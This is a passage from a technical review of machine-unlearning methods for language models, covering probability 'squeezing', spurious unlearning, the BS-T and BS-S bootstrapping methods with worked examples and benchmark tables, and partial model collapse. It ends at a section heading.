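They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answers to 500 of the questions. During DPO, all the answers they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position along the preferred answer. The log-probability of this string rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen in ordinary training.

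Ren and Sutherland also asked ChatGPT to rephrase the rejected answers. In their runs, the probability of these rephrasings fell during DPO, though more slowly than that of the originals, as one would expect if *K* was lowering it. The probability went instead to tokens the model already favoured, regardless of their meaning. The researchers suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat stock phrases after such training.

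Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) study a closely related problem in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it "likelihood displacement": the answer that DPO is supposed to favour becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland report that this token-level analysis agrees well with their own. Squeezing may explain the displacement. If neither answer in the pair is the model's most likely answer, sharply lowering the probability of the rejected one can shift probability from the preferred answer to a third.

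An experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports the claim that improbable targets make squeezing worse. They first trained a model on both answers in each pair, which made the rejected answers more likely, and then ran DPO as usual. Other answers lost probability more slowly than without the extra step, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, likewise attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to reject. DPO has a built-in factor that damps the push against these answers, but often not enough. On this view, squeezing results from unregulated pushing, and preference training can avoid it.

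Unlearning starts from the opposite situation. On TOFU, the target responses are extremely likely because the researcher has just trained the model on them. The formula for small steps suggests that many alternatives can gain probability at first, and that the gains concentrate on a few only once the target has become improbable. At that stage, GA pushes the target down hardest, while NPO has mostly stopped. Results from DPO may therefore not carry over to unlearning, so the effect needs to be measured there directly.

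### Spurious unlearning

Li and colleagues use the term "spurious unlearning" for cases in which a model scores well on forgetting but still gives the information in other words. Their main example is a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Probability and ROUGE dropped sharply, and the inverted truth ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but the answer still contained the fact.

They give seven further examples for NPO, of varying strength. In a convincing one, the question asks for a novel on the same theme as "The Town That Drowned". The unlearned model still names "The Village That Vanished", a title it could hardly have guessed, even though its probability score is only 0.17. In a weaker one, the question is how a childhood in Taipei inspired an author's work on sustainability, and the answer mentions Taipei and its greenery. The target response was about urbanization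 and its effect on the environment. Taipei and sustainability are both in the question, so a model never trained on text about this author could have written much the same. All of these are single answers from greedy decoding, so they don't show what repeated sampling might produce.

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues have another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate answers from 0 to 5 for naturalness and similarity. Naturalness measures fluency, to catch collapses such as the endless "always", and the model is given only the answer when rating it. Similarity measures how close the answer is in meaning to the target response, and the model is told to ignore differences in wording.

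The instructions for the similarity scale contradict themselves. They define 5 as success, with higher scores better, but also as identical meaning, which in unlearning is complete failure. Li and colleagues treat high scores as closeness in meaning when they analyse squeezing, but as a good result when they compare methods. Most of the prompt supports the first reading, and the ratings below make sense on it. Still, a judge that follows the other instruction on some answers would at least add noise to the ratings. The prompt also asks for four decimal places, much more precision than such a rating can have.

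### Likelihood bands and probability curves

Two experiments on squeezing each used a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors as the material to forget. The first tested whether a model's likely answers are close in meaning to the target response. Li and colleagues collected answers from the original model by beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once. They sorted the answers by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%, and had the judge rate each group's similarity to the target responses. The top group was the most similar.

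They then rated what models produce after unlearning. Answers from the NPO model scored slightly below the top group and above the middle group. The retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, scored considerably lower. Its score is the right baseline for the Taipei example because it reflects what a model can guess from the question. NPO evidently leaves more information than that in the model, so cases like Hsiao Yun-Hwa's are not isolated.

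This result could also have a simpler explanation. NPO may have failed to remove the information, and paraphrases that were already likely may have stayed likely without becoming more so. The second experiment tests this more directly by tracking each group's log-probabilities during training. Under both GA and NPO, the likely answers at first became more probable while the target response became less so. This gain lasted under NPO but faded under GA, which later ruined the model.

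Those curves are the best evidence that squeezing happens in unlearning. But they don't show how much probability moved, because a logarithm magnifies changes in rare answers. An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand gains 4.6 in log-probability and still almost never appears.

### Likely answers and paraphrases

Softmax probabilities sum to one, so when the target loses probability, at least one alternative gains some. If training can move the logits freely, the most likely alternative always gains. Both results hold whatever the tokens mean. In the four-token example the winner was "Mandarin", which would be a false answer and so one way for unlearning to succeed, but under GA the winner can be "always".

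The claim that paraphrases gain probability is empirical. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the way models generalize from their original training, but they do not test this explanation. A more specific explanation follows from how GA and NPO work. Both lower the probability of every token in the target response, given the target's own preceding words. Zhai and colleagues found that with a tenth of TOFU's authors to forget, only about 28% of the tokens in the target responses carry sensitive information, so most of the suppressed tokens are phrasing. The first target token is part of the author's name, and if the most likely alternative is "She", the model begins a different sentence. Training never directly lowered the probability of "English" after "She mainly writes in", so that probability fell only as far as the network treats this context as similar to the original one.

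The results on preference training fit this explanation better than they first seem to. The rephrasings that became less probable in Ren and Sutherland's runs came from ChatGPT and may not have been likely answers for the model, whereas Li and colleagues tracked answers that the model itself had generated. High probability before training may therefore predict which answers become more probable, including paraphrases when they were already likely. The likelihood bands can't separate the effect of prior probability from that of similar meaning, because the most probable answers were also the closest in meaning. A cleaner test would compare likely answers that differ in meaning with unlikely paraphrases.

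The method that Zhai and colleagues propose flattens the logits of the *K* most likely tokens (this *K* is unrelated to the similarity factor above). When they set *K* to 1, the model's utility collapsed to about 0.0001, which they attribute to probability shifting easily to synonyms. Utility measures what the model has kept about other subjects, so the collapse shows that the method damaged the model, but not whether synonyms were involved. Checking that would require reading the model's answers.

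BS-T and BS-S suppress the model's likely tokens or answers along with the target response. They choose what to suppress by its probability, so they catch paraphrases of the target only when those paraphrases are among the likely answers.

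## Suppressing the model's confident answers along with the target

Suppressing only the target response can make other likely answers more probable. An obvious remedy is to suppress those answers too, and Li and colleagues propose two methods that do this. They argue that unlearning has to penalize close alternatives to the target, because the model will otherwise produce them instead. They also argue that it has to work on both whole answers and single tokens, or the harmful content may reappear in a longer reply.

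The approach is called "bootstrapping" because it uses the model's own predictions as additional unlearning targets. Self-distillation, an older technique, also trains a model on its own predictions, but reinforces them. Bootstrapping-token (BS-T) suppresses likely next tokens, called local beliefs, and bootstrapping-sequence (BS-S) suppresses whole answers, called global beliefs.

### How BS-T works

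BS-T starts from a question in the forget set and its target response. Each training step has five parts:

1. Run the model on the question and the target response to get its probabilities for the next token at every position, given the target's own preceding words.
2. At each position, keep the *k* most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Call this list *q*.
3. Mix *q* with the target token, using a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
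4. Compute the loss by multiplying each token's log-probability by its share of the mixture and adding up the results over all positions.
5. Add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, if there is one, and change the parameters to lower the total.

The mixture and the loss are

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BST}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_i \sum_v t^{\,i}_v \log \pi^{\,i}_v\Big]$$

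where *i* runs over positions and *v* over tokens. With $\lambda$ at zero, only the target token remains and BS-T is the same as GA.

Because *q* comes from the model, training could lower the loss by changing *q* itself. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating *q* as constant during each training step. The next step recomputes *q* from the updated model, so the list of tokens to suppress changes as the model does.

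In the four-token example, the model gives "English" 0.70, "Mandarin" 0.20, "Cantonese" 0.06 and "French" 0.04. With *k* = 2, BS-T keeps "English" and "Mandarin", whose probabilities add up to 0.90, and rescales them to 0.78 and 0.22. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.89 "English" and 0.11 "Mandarin". As with GA, the logits change by the learning rate times the difference between the model's probabilities and the mixture, $\Delta z = \eta(\pi - t)$. One step with $\eta$ = 1 gives:

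| Token | Change in logit, GA | Change in logit, BS-T | Probability after GA | Probability after BS-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.597 | 0.641 |
| Mandarin | +0.20 | +0.09 | 0.281 | 0.242 |
| Cantonese | +0.06 | +0.06 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| French | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

BS-T is meant to suppress two tokens, one of which is "Mandarin". The logit for "Mandarin" still rises under BS-T, but by less than half as much as under GA. The target's logit also falls more slowly than under GA.

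### When BS-T lowers an alternative

Let *Z* be the total probability of the *k* most likely tokens, 0.90 in the example. For a token *i* in that set, other than the target, *q* is $\pi_i / Z$ and the change in logit is

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{Z}\right)$$

GA would raise this logit by $\eta\,\pi_i$. BS-T therefore reduces the increase for a likely alternative, and reverses it only if $\lambda$ is larger than $Z$, which would require a $\lambda$ above 0.90 in the example. The logits of tokens outside the set rise as much as under GA.

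If the *k* tokens hold all the probability, *Z* is 1 and every logit, including the target's, changes by $(1-\lambda)$ times what GA would give. BS-T is then just GA with smaller steps, and causes as much squeezing by the time it has suppressed the target equally far. Setting *k* to 4 in the example shows the difference. After nine steps with $\lambda$ = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Token | Start | *k* = 4 (GA at half strength) | *k* = 2 |
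|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Mandarin | 0.20 | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| Cantonese | 0.06 | 0.044 | 0.104 |
| French | 0.04 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

With *k* = 2, BS-T spreads the probability more widely because the tokens outside the set rise at full strength while "Mandarin" is held back. "Mandarin" still ends up with most of the probability.

To make the 8-billion-parameter model forget a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors, Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ = 0.2 and *k* = 10. At those settings, BS-T lowers a likely alternative's logit only where the ten most probable tokens have a combined probability below 0.2, which must be rare in a model that has just learned the answers. Where their combined probability is near 1, BS-T is roughly GA at 0.8 of its strength.

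Li and colleagues mention that the model's predictions can be smoothed before they are used, and doing this with a temperature could change the result. Applying a temperature of 2 to the two tokens in the example gives "Mandarin" a share of 0.35 instead of 0.22, and its logit then rises by only 0.03. If the two tokens had equal shares, its logit would fall by 0.05. So a high enough temperature would make BS-T suppress the alternatives outright, as its description suggests. But Li and colleagues list only $\lambda$ and *k* as settings for tuning BS-T.

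### A sign error in the theorem

Li and colleagues support BS-T with a theorem about *G*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For any token *v* other than the target, it states that

$$G_{\mathrm{BST}}[v] = G_{\mathrm{GA}}[v] + \lambda\, q[v]$$

The proof derives the same equation with a minus sign, then restates it with a plus sign "after rearrangement", though rearranging cannot change that sign. The mismatch comes from a reversed sign in the paper's gradient for GA, which carries over to BS-T. Correcting it flips both gradients and makes the plus sign correct.

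BS-T therefore adds a downward push on the likely alternatives. The theorem doesn't compare that push with the upward one that GA already gives them, which is usually larger, so it doesn't support the accompanying remark that BS-T suppresses "the whole neighborhood rather than creating a new peak". BS-T also reduces the downward push on the target by $\lambda(1-q_y)$, which is exactly the total downward push it adds on the alternatives.

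### How BS-S works

BS-T has a blind spot that follows from its first step. It looks only at positions in the target response, so it can push against "Mandarin" after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", but never directly against "English" after "She mainly writes in". BS-S can reach that sentence if the model generates it. For each question in the forget set, the published algorithm does the following:

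1. Sample *N* answers from the current model at a chosen temperature.
2. Compute the BS-T loss on the question and its target response.
3. Compute the BS-T loss on the question and each sampled answer, and average these.
4. Combine the two with a second weight, $\lambda_S$, add any retain loss and update the parameters.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSS}} = (1-\lambda_S)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}(\theta; \hat{D}_f)$$

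Here $\hat{D}_f$ is the set of sampled answers. GA, NPO or another unlearning loss can replace the BS-T loss. For the same experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues chose *N* = 4 and $\lambda_S$ = 0.6, so the target response has a weight of 0.40 and each sampled answer has a weight of 0.15.

The algorithm doesn't filter its samples by likelihood, so a false answer the model generates, such as "She writes in Mandarin", gets the same weight as a correct paraphrase.

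### Why the sampling temperature matters

Li and colleagues distinguish an off-policy version of BS-S, which samples once before training, from an on-policy version, which keeps sampling from the model as it changes. They say they use the on-policy version. Only this version can respond to answers that first become likely during unlearning.

Whether it suppresses anything depends on the temperature. Suppose the model samples at a temperature of 1 and training applies GA to the samples. In the four-token example, the model draws "English" 70% of the time, and each such draw lowers the logit of "English" by 0.30. The other 30% of draws produce another token, and suppressing that token raises the logit of "English" by 0.70. The average change is

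$$0.7 \times (-0.30) + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0$$

The same holds for every other token, and at every position of a longer answer. Individual samples push the model in different directions, but these pushes average to zero. With the BS-T loss instead of GA, a small average push remains against the *k* most likely tokens, unless they hold all the probability.

At a temperature of 0.5, the model samples "English" about 92% of the time, more often than its actual probability of 0.70. Suppressing the samples now lowers the logit of "English" by 0.22 on average. If "Mandarin" later became the most probable token, most samples would contain "Mandarin" and training would suppress that instead. Low-temperature, on-policy sampling therefore suppresses whichever answer is most probable at the time, as a remedy for squeezing needs to do. A temperature above 1 would raise that answer's logit on average. The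 algorithm takes the temperature as an input, but Li and colleagues list only $\lambda_S$ and *N* among the settings they tuned for BS-S.

### Theory for fixed samples, practice with fresh ones

For off-policy BS-S, Li and colleagues prove that one training step changes the log-probability of any answer by a weighted sum of BS-T pushes, one from the target response and one from each sample. Each push is weighted in proportion to *K*, which measures how similarly the network processes two texts. An answer that resembles any of the samples will therefore tend to lose probability, even if it was not sampled itself. This plausibly explains why BS-S generalizes better than BS-T, though the theorem does not establish how large *K* is for actual paraphrases.

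The proof requires the samples to stay fixed. In the on-policy version, changing the parameters also changes which answers the model is likely to produce, so the exact gradient includes an extra term. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this case and leave it to future work.

The gap may be narrower than it sounds. The paper's pseudocode samples answers, computes the loss on them and takes the gradient. Standard software would treat the sampled text as fixed during that calculation. If the program follows the pseudocode, it never computes the extra term, and each step is the off-policy update on freshly drawn samples. The theorem then describes each step correctly but doesn't cover how the samples change between steps.

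### The measured curves

The best evidence that the methods counter squeezing comes from probabilities that Li and colleagues tracked during training. Under NPO, the original model's likely answers became more probable as the target response became less probable. Under BS-T and BS-S, both the target response and the likely answers steadily became less probable.

BS-S trains against such answers directly, so this result is expected. The BS-T curves are better than the single-position formula predicts. At the chosen settings, that formula usually predicts higher logits for likely alternatives. One possible reason for the difference is that all answers depend on the same parameters, so training against one wording can also make similar ones less likely. Another is general damage to the model, which lowered the same curves late in GA training. BS-T keeps much more utility than GA, so damage on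 that scale seems unlikely.

The lost probability must have gone to other answers. The curves for the target and its likely neighbours don't show which ones, so finding out what the model answers instead requires looking at its outputs.

### What the models answered

Li and colleagues show answers from the 1-billion-parameter model after each method. Asked which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the BS-T model answered, "Her works are predominantly penned in the Taiwanese dialect." This is fluent and false, which is roughly the desired behavior for a model that never learned the fact. The BS-S model did not name a language, but its long sentence broke down into strings such as "hers-been translation agony".

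For the novel resembling "The Town That Drowned", NPO still gave the real title, "The Village That Vanished". BS-T produced "The City That Lights Out" and BS-S produced "The Streetpiece That Split", so on this question both methods clearly removed something that NPO had left in place.

The example about Aysha Al-Hashim is less convincing. The question is whether her books are available in languages other than English, and the target response is that they have been widely translated, including into French, Spanish and Arabic. BS-T and BS-S both answered that her books are available in many languages. Li and colleagues count the omission of the list as success, but both models still answered the question correctly. A model with no knowledge of her might well guess the same, so judging this case requires the retrained model's answer.

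As a broader check, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the answers of the 8-billion-parameter models. BS-T and BS-S scored higher than the other methods on both naturalness and similarity. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues define a higher similarity score as a less similar answer, which would make the high similarity scores a good result. But in the judge's prompt, a high score mostly means closeness in meaning, so the slides' definition is right only if they reversed the scores afterwards.

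### Scores on TOFU

Li and colleagues ran their main comparison in OpenUnlearning, the shared code library. The comparison includes GradDiff and RMU. GradDiff combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU, which was introduced with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set. The main score is the harmonic mean of the memorization score and a utility score, so higher is better.

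| Authors to forget | Parameters | NPO | RMU | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 billion | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3 billion | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 8 billion | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
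| 1% | 1 billion | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beats every competing method in all nine settings, by 0.01 to 0.06. BS-T is weaker. It matches NPO to two decimals in two settings and loses to it in one, and its only large advantage comes when the largest model has to forget 5% of the authors. When only 1% must be forgotten, every method falls well short of the retrained model on the two larger models.

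These numbers have no error bars, and Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs with different random seeds, so small differences are hard to interpret. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slightly different absolute scores after rerunning all its methods from the public versions of the benchmark models. BS-S's 0.01 lead over NPO on the largest model, when 10% of the data is to be forgotten, could easily be variation of this sort. A lead in all nine settings is better evidence than any single gap, although the same team ran them all with the same tuning procedure.

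The tuning also favours the new methods somewhat. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same combination of memorization and utility that they report. They tried 25 configurations each for BS-T and BS-S, 12 for NPO and 7 for GradDiff. If scores vary by chance, the best of 25 attempts will tend to beat the best of 12 even when the methods are equally good.

The baselines' performance also varies a great deal between studies. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scores only 0.29 in this comparison on the largest model with 10% of the data to forget. When Dorna and colleagues introduced OpenUnlearning, they ranked SimNPO first of eight methods using ten measures, though they had reservations about the ranking procedure. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a method's ranking evidently depends partly on factors other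 than the method itself.

### An unexplained gain

The comparison between BS-T and GradDiff is puzzling. Li and colleagues note that BS-T becomes GradDiff when $\lambda$ is zero, yet on the largest model, with 10% of the data to forget, GradDiff scores 0.50 and BS-T scores 0.63. That gap is far larger than any between BS-S and the best competing method.

At $\lambda$ = 0.2, with nearly all the probability in the ten most likely tokens, the formula scales the GA part by 0.8, which makes BS-T equivalent to GradDiff with 1.25 times the retain weight. But Li and colleagues had already tuned that weight over values from 0.5 to 10, so a change of that size should not add 0.13. The distribution may become much flatter during training, which would lower *Z* and make BS-T differ more from GA. A temperature or some detail of the implementation could also explain the difference.

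In Li and colleagues' ablation, which varies one part of the method at a time, BS-T's score depends strongly on $\lambda$, peaks at 0.2, and hardly changes as *k* goes from 5 to 50. The small effect of *k* makes sense if five tokens already hold most of the probability. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results at a higher $\lambda$ to excessive suppression, but when *Z* is close to 1, the formula implies that a higher $\lambda$ weakens the overall suppression.

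For BS-S, they tried several losses on the same model and forget set. Comparing each with the score of its counterpart without sampled answers shows how much the samples add:

| Loss | Without sampled answers | With sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.64 |

WGA is a version of GA that gives less weight to tokens that are already improbable, and all four rows include training on the retain set. Li and colleagues say that sampled answers consistently improve the score, but with NPO the score does not improve at two decimals. Memorization rises from 0.57 to 0.58 and utility drops from 0.70 to 0.68. In this experiment, the choice of loss matters much more than the samples do.

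### What the headline score can detect

Li and colleagues criticize probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio because unlearning looks successful on these metrics when a model merely rewords the target. Their own memorization score still relies partly on such metrics. It is the harmonic mean of four measures, each inverted so that a higher value means more forgetting: extraction strength, exact memorization (the share of the target's tokens that the model predicts correctly), the probability of paraphrases, and a version of the truth ratio.

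Two of these take paraphrases into account, which makes the score better than ROUGE alone. But they use only paraphrases written in advance, so "She mainly writes in English" affects the score only if it is close to one of them.

The memorization score does not detect the failure that BS-T and BS-S are supposed to fix. On the 1-billion-parameter model with 10% of authors to forget, NPO scores 0.58, which matches the retrained model and so counts as perfect forgetting, while BS-T scores 0.56. But in this same setting, the NPO model named English as the novelist's language and reproduced the title "The Village That Vanished". A higher score is therefore weak evidence that BS-T and BS-S have fixed the failure, and the outputs and probability curves are more relevant.

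The utility score includes a classifier that checks for gibberish by rating the fluency of answers to questions about the forget set. Li and colleagues leave privacy out of the main score.

They also don't test whether the knowledge comes back easily. Dorna and colleagues recommend two tests for this. One is to retrain the unlearned model briefly on the forgotten material and compare how fast it recovers the knowledge with how fast a model that never had it learns it. The other is to quantize the model, storing its parameters with less precision, which should not bring back knowledge the model no longer has. A method that lowers the probability of many wordings could still fail both tests.

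### Hazardous knowledge and real texts

On WMDP, where guessing scores 0.25, Li and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and checked its general knowledge with MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GradDiff | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| BS-T | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| BS-S | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

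Both methods keep far more general knowledge than GradDiff and NPO, which is among their clearest gains. BS-S nearly ties with RMU, scoring 0.03 lower on biology, the same on cybersecurity and 0.01 lower on MMLU. Li and colleagues call BS-S the best trade-off overall, but someone who cared more about general knowledge could reasonably choose RMU. Gaps of 0.01 mean little, because an accuracy of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.007 even across all 3,668 WMDP questions, and a larger one on a single subject.

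On the news articles in MUSE, BS-S reduces word-for-word recall to 0.27, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.20 for the retrained model. BS-S and NPO both reduce knowledge of the content to 0.33, compared with 0.32 for the retrained model. BS-S retains slightly more knowledge of other articles than NPO (0.48 against 0.47), but both retain less than the retrained model (0.56).

The Harry Potter results depend on what counts as success:

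| Method | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Retrained | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| WGA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| BS-T | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| BS-S | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

A model retrained without the novels still scores 0.30 on questions about them, because some answers can be guessed or appear elsewhere. Zero is much too low by that standard, and a score that low is also a privacy risk. SimNPO comes much closer to the retrained model on all three measures, although Li and colleagues describe its forgetting as far from complete and present the zeros as complete forgetting. BS-T and BS-S do better than WGA, which also reaches zero, but they lose almost half the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

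### Cost and tuning

BS-T adds little computation because the model already computes the probabilities that BS-T uses. On the 1-billion-parameter model, each pass through the data takes about as long as with WGA or RMU. BS-S is slower because the model generates answers during training and then trains on them. With *N* = 4, it trains on five answers per question in the forget set instead of one.

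Memory use also grows in proportion to *N*. Li and colleagues say that training with *N* above 5 does not fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, although they also mention a best score of 0.65 at *N* = 10. Using three samples instead of one helps noticeably, but further samples add little, so the limit may not matter much in practice.

Tuning could be the greater burden. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are sensitive to their mixing weights, which typically need adjusting for each dataset and model. On TOFU, a researcher can tune the weights using known answers and the utility score. A developer with a real deletion request would first have to build a test of whether the knowledge is gone.

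### Later work

Li and colleagues presented the two methods at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and contributed their code to OpenUnlearning, so others can now test them. No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) would have been a natural place for one, since it uses TOFU, MUSE and WMDP and the same three sizes of Llama model on TOFU. It takes seven competing methods from OpenUnlearning, including NPO, RMU, SimNPO and WGA, but not BS-T or BS-S.

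*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses the model's likely tokens differently, for comparison rather than as knowledge to remove. Its method, MASC, compares the target token only with the *k* alternatives the model ranks highest, and aims to stop the model from clearly preferring the target to them.

If the target token's probability within that small group is at most $\rho$ at *m* positions, its probability over the whole vocabulary is also at most $\rho$ at those positions, and the probability of the whole target response is at most $\rho^m$. With $\rho = 1/2$ and $m = 18$, that is less than four in a million. This bound covers only the exact wording of the target, so a model could meet it and still answer, "She mainly writes in English."

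## Training the model on its own selected answers

BS-T and BS-S make a model's likely answers less probable. A researcher can instead select acceptable answers from the model's own output and train the model to give them more often, so that the unwanted answer becomes less probable. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux et al., 2025) proposes one such method, partial model collapse (PMC).

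Model collapse is the loss of variety that can follow when developers repeatedly train a model on its own output. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and a researcher draws two samples and resets the probabilities to match the counts. Half the time, both samples are the same answer. The other answer then has probability zero and can never appear again. Developers normally try to prevent collapse. PMC causes it deliberately, but only on questions in the forget set.

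### The case against written targets

PMC needs only the questions, whereas gradient ascent and NPO train on the target response. To remove a private answer with either of those methods, a developer needs a copy of it and uses it at every training step. Scholten and colleagues argue that this contradicts the principle of using private data as little as possible and risks reinforcing the information. It can also be impractical, because the original data may be unavailable, the developer may not know which training text led to an output, and the answer may have no single correct wording.

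They also expect this training to damage the model less. The model was already likely to give the answers it generated, so training on them should change it less than training it on a fixed refusal or pushing it away from a fixed text.

With PMC, nobody has to supply the private answer, but the training program still processes it, which weakens the privacy argument. In the experiments, PMC scores each new answer by comparing it with the model's original answer to the same question. On TOFU, that original answer is almost the private answer, since the three models' original answers had an overlap of 0.92 to 0.99 with the target responses. The program has to store those answers, and early samples may contain the same information, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. The questions can also reveal private information. One gives an invented author's date of birth, birthplace and genre, and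 asks for the name.

### How PMC works

For each question in the forget set, one training step does the following:

1. Sample *n* answers from the current model.
2. Score each answer with a reward function *r*.
3. Select one answer, favouring those with high rewards.
4. Compute an ordinary training loss that makes the selected answer more probable.
5. Add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and update the parameters.

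The next step samples from the updated model, so PMC is on-policy.

The reward is one minus ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the original answer is "She writes in English". "She writes in Mandarin" shares three of the original's four words and gets a reward of 0.25. "Her books are English novels" shares only one and gets 0.75, even though it reveals that she writes in English and the first answer doesn't. The maximum reward of 1 requires an answer with no words in common with the original.

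To select an answer, PMC uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\exp(r_1/\tau) + \dots + \exp(r_n/\tau)}$$

This rule is a softmax over rewards with temperature $\tau$, where $r_i$ is the reward of answer *i* and $s_i$ is the chance of selecting it. Given two answers with rewards 1 and 0, the rule selects the better one 73% of the time at $\tau$ = 1 and almost always at $\tau$ = 0.1. In their experiments, Scholten and colleagues take the answer with the highest reward, which is what the rule does as $\tau$ approaches zero.

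Training on the selected answer makes the other answers less probable without having to specify them. Take the earlier example in which the next token is "English" with probability 0.70, "Mandarin" 0.20, "Cantonese" 0.06 and "French" 0.04. If the selected answer contains "Mandarin", one step of ordinary training with a learning rate of 1 raises that token's logit by 0.80. It lowers every other token's logit by that token's own probability, so the most probable alternative, "English", falls the most, by 0.70, and "French" falls by only 0.04. The probability of "English" drops from 0.70 to 0.39. Gradient ascent, which trains against "English" directly, only reduced it to 0.60, and it raised the logit of "Mandarin", the most probable alternative to "English", more than any other. However, training on the selected answer in this example teaches the model to say something false.

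### Why the selected answers take over

Let *a* be the total probability of all acceptable answers. With strict selection, the chosen answer is acceptable whenever at least one of the *n* samples is. If the model then learned to match the selected answers exactly, the new probability would be

$$a' = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

With *n* = 5, three starting points develop as follows:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
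|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softer selection is slower. With $\tau$ = 1 and rewards of 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, the first round would raise 0.10 only to 0.19.

Theorem 1 in the PMC paper extends this to rewards of any size up to a maximum $r^*$. On every question in the forget set, as the number of rounds *t* grows,

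$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x)}\big] \to e^{r^*} \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[e^{r(x)}\big] \to 0$$

Under the theorem, the model ends up giving only answers with the maximum reward. The theorem assumes that these answers have nonzero probability at the start, which rules out the last row of the table. It also assumes that no question is in both the forget set and the retain set, and that every round is ideal, with no error from drawing too few samples or from a network that cannot match the selected answers exactly.

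The proof first uses the separation of the two sets to treat them as independent problems. On forget questions, each round then multiplies an answer's probability by

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e^{r(x_i)}}\right]$$

where the $x_i$ are the other sampled answers. An answer that tends to score higher than its competitors has a factor above one and gains probability. If *n* is 1, there are no competitors, the factor is exactly one, and nothing changes. The rest of the proof comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, who studied image generators trained on selected samples of their own output.

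The theorem therefore concerns rewards, and it implies forgetting only if the reward measures forgetting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) likewise summarizes the earlier result as showing that selection optimizes a fixed preference. If the rule preferred the most common answer, as in self-distillation by majority vote, the same loop would reinforce the answers the model already gives most often. With the ROUGE-L reward, the theorem guarantees only that the wording will be different.

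The assumption of ideal rounds is also strong. In practice, each pass through the data draws one batch of *n* answers per question. If acceptable answers have a total probability of 0.001, a batch of five has a 99.5% chance of containing none, in which case the model trains on an unacceptable answer. Questions also share the network's parameters, so training on the forget set can change answers to retained questions even when the two sets don't overlap.

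### Experiments on three models

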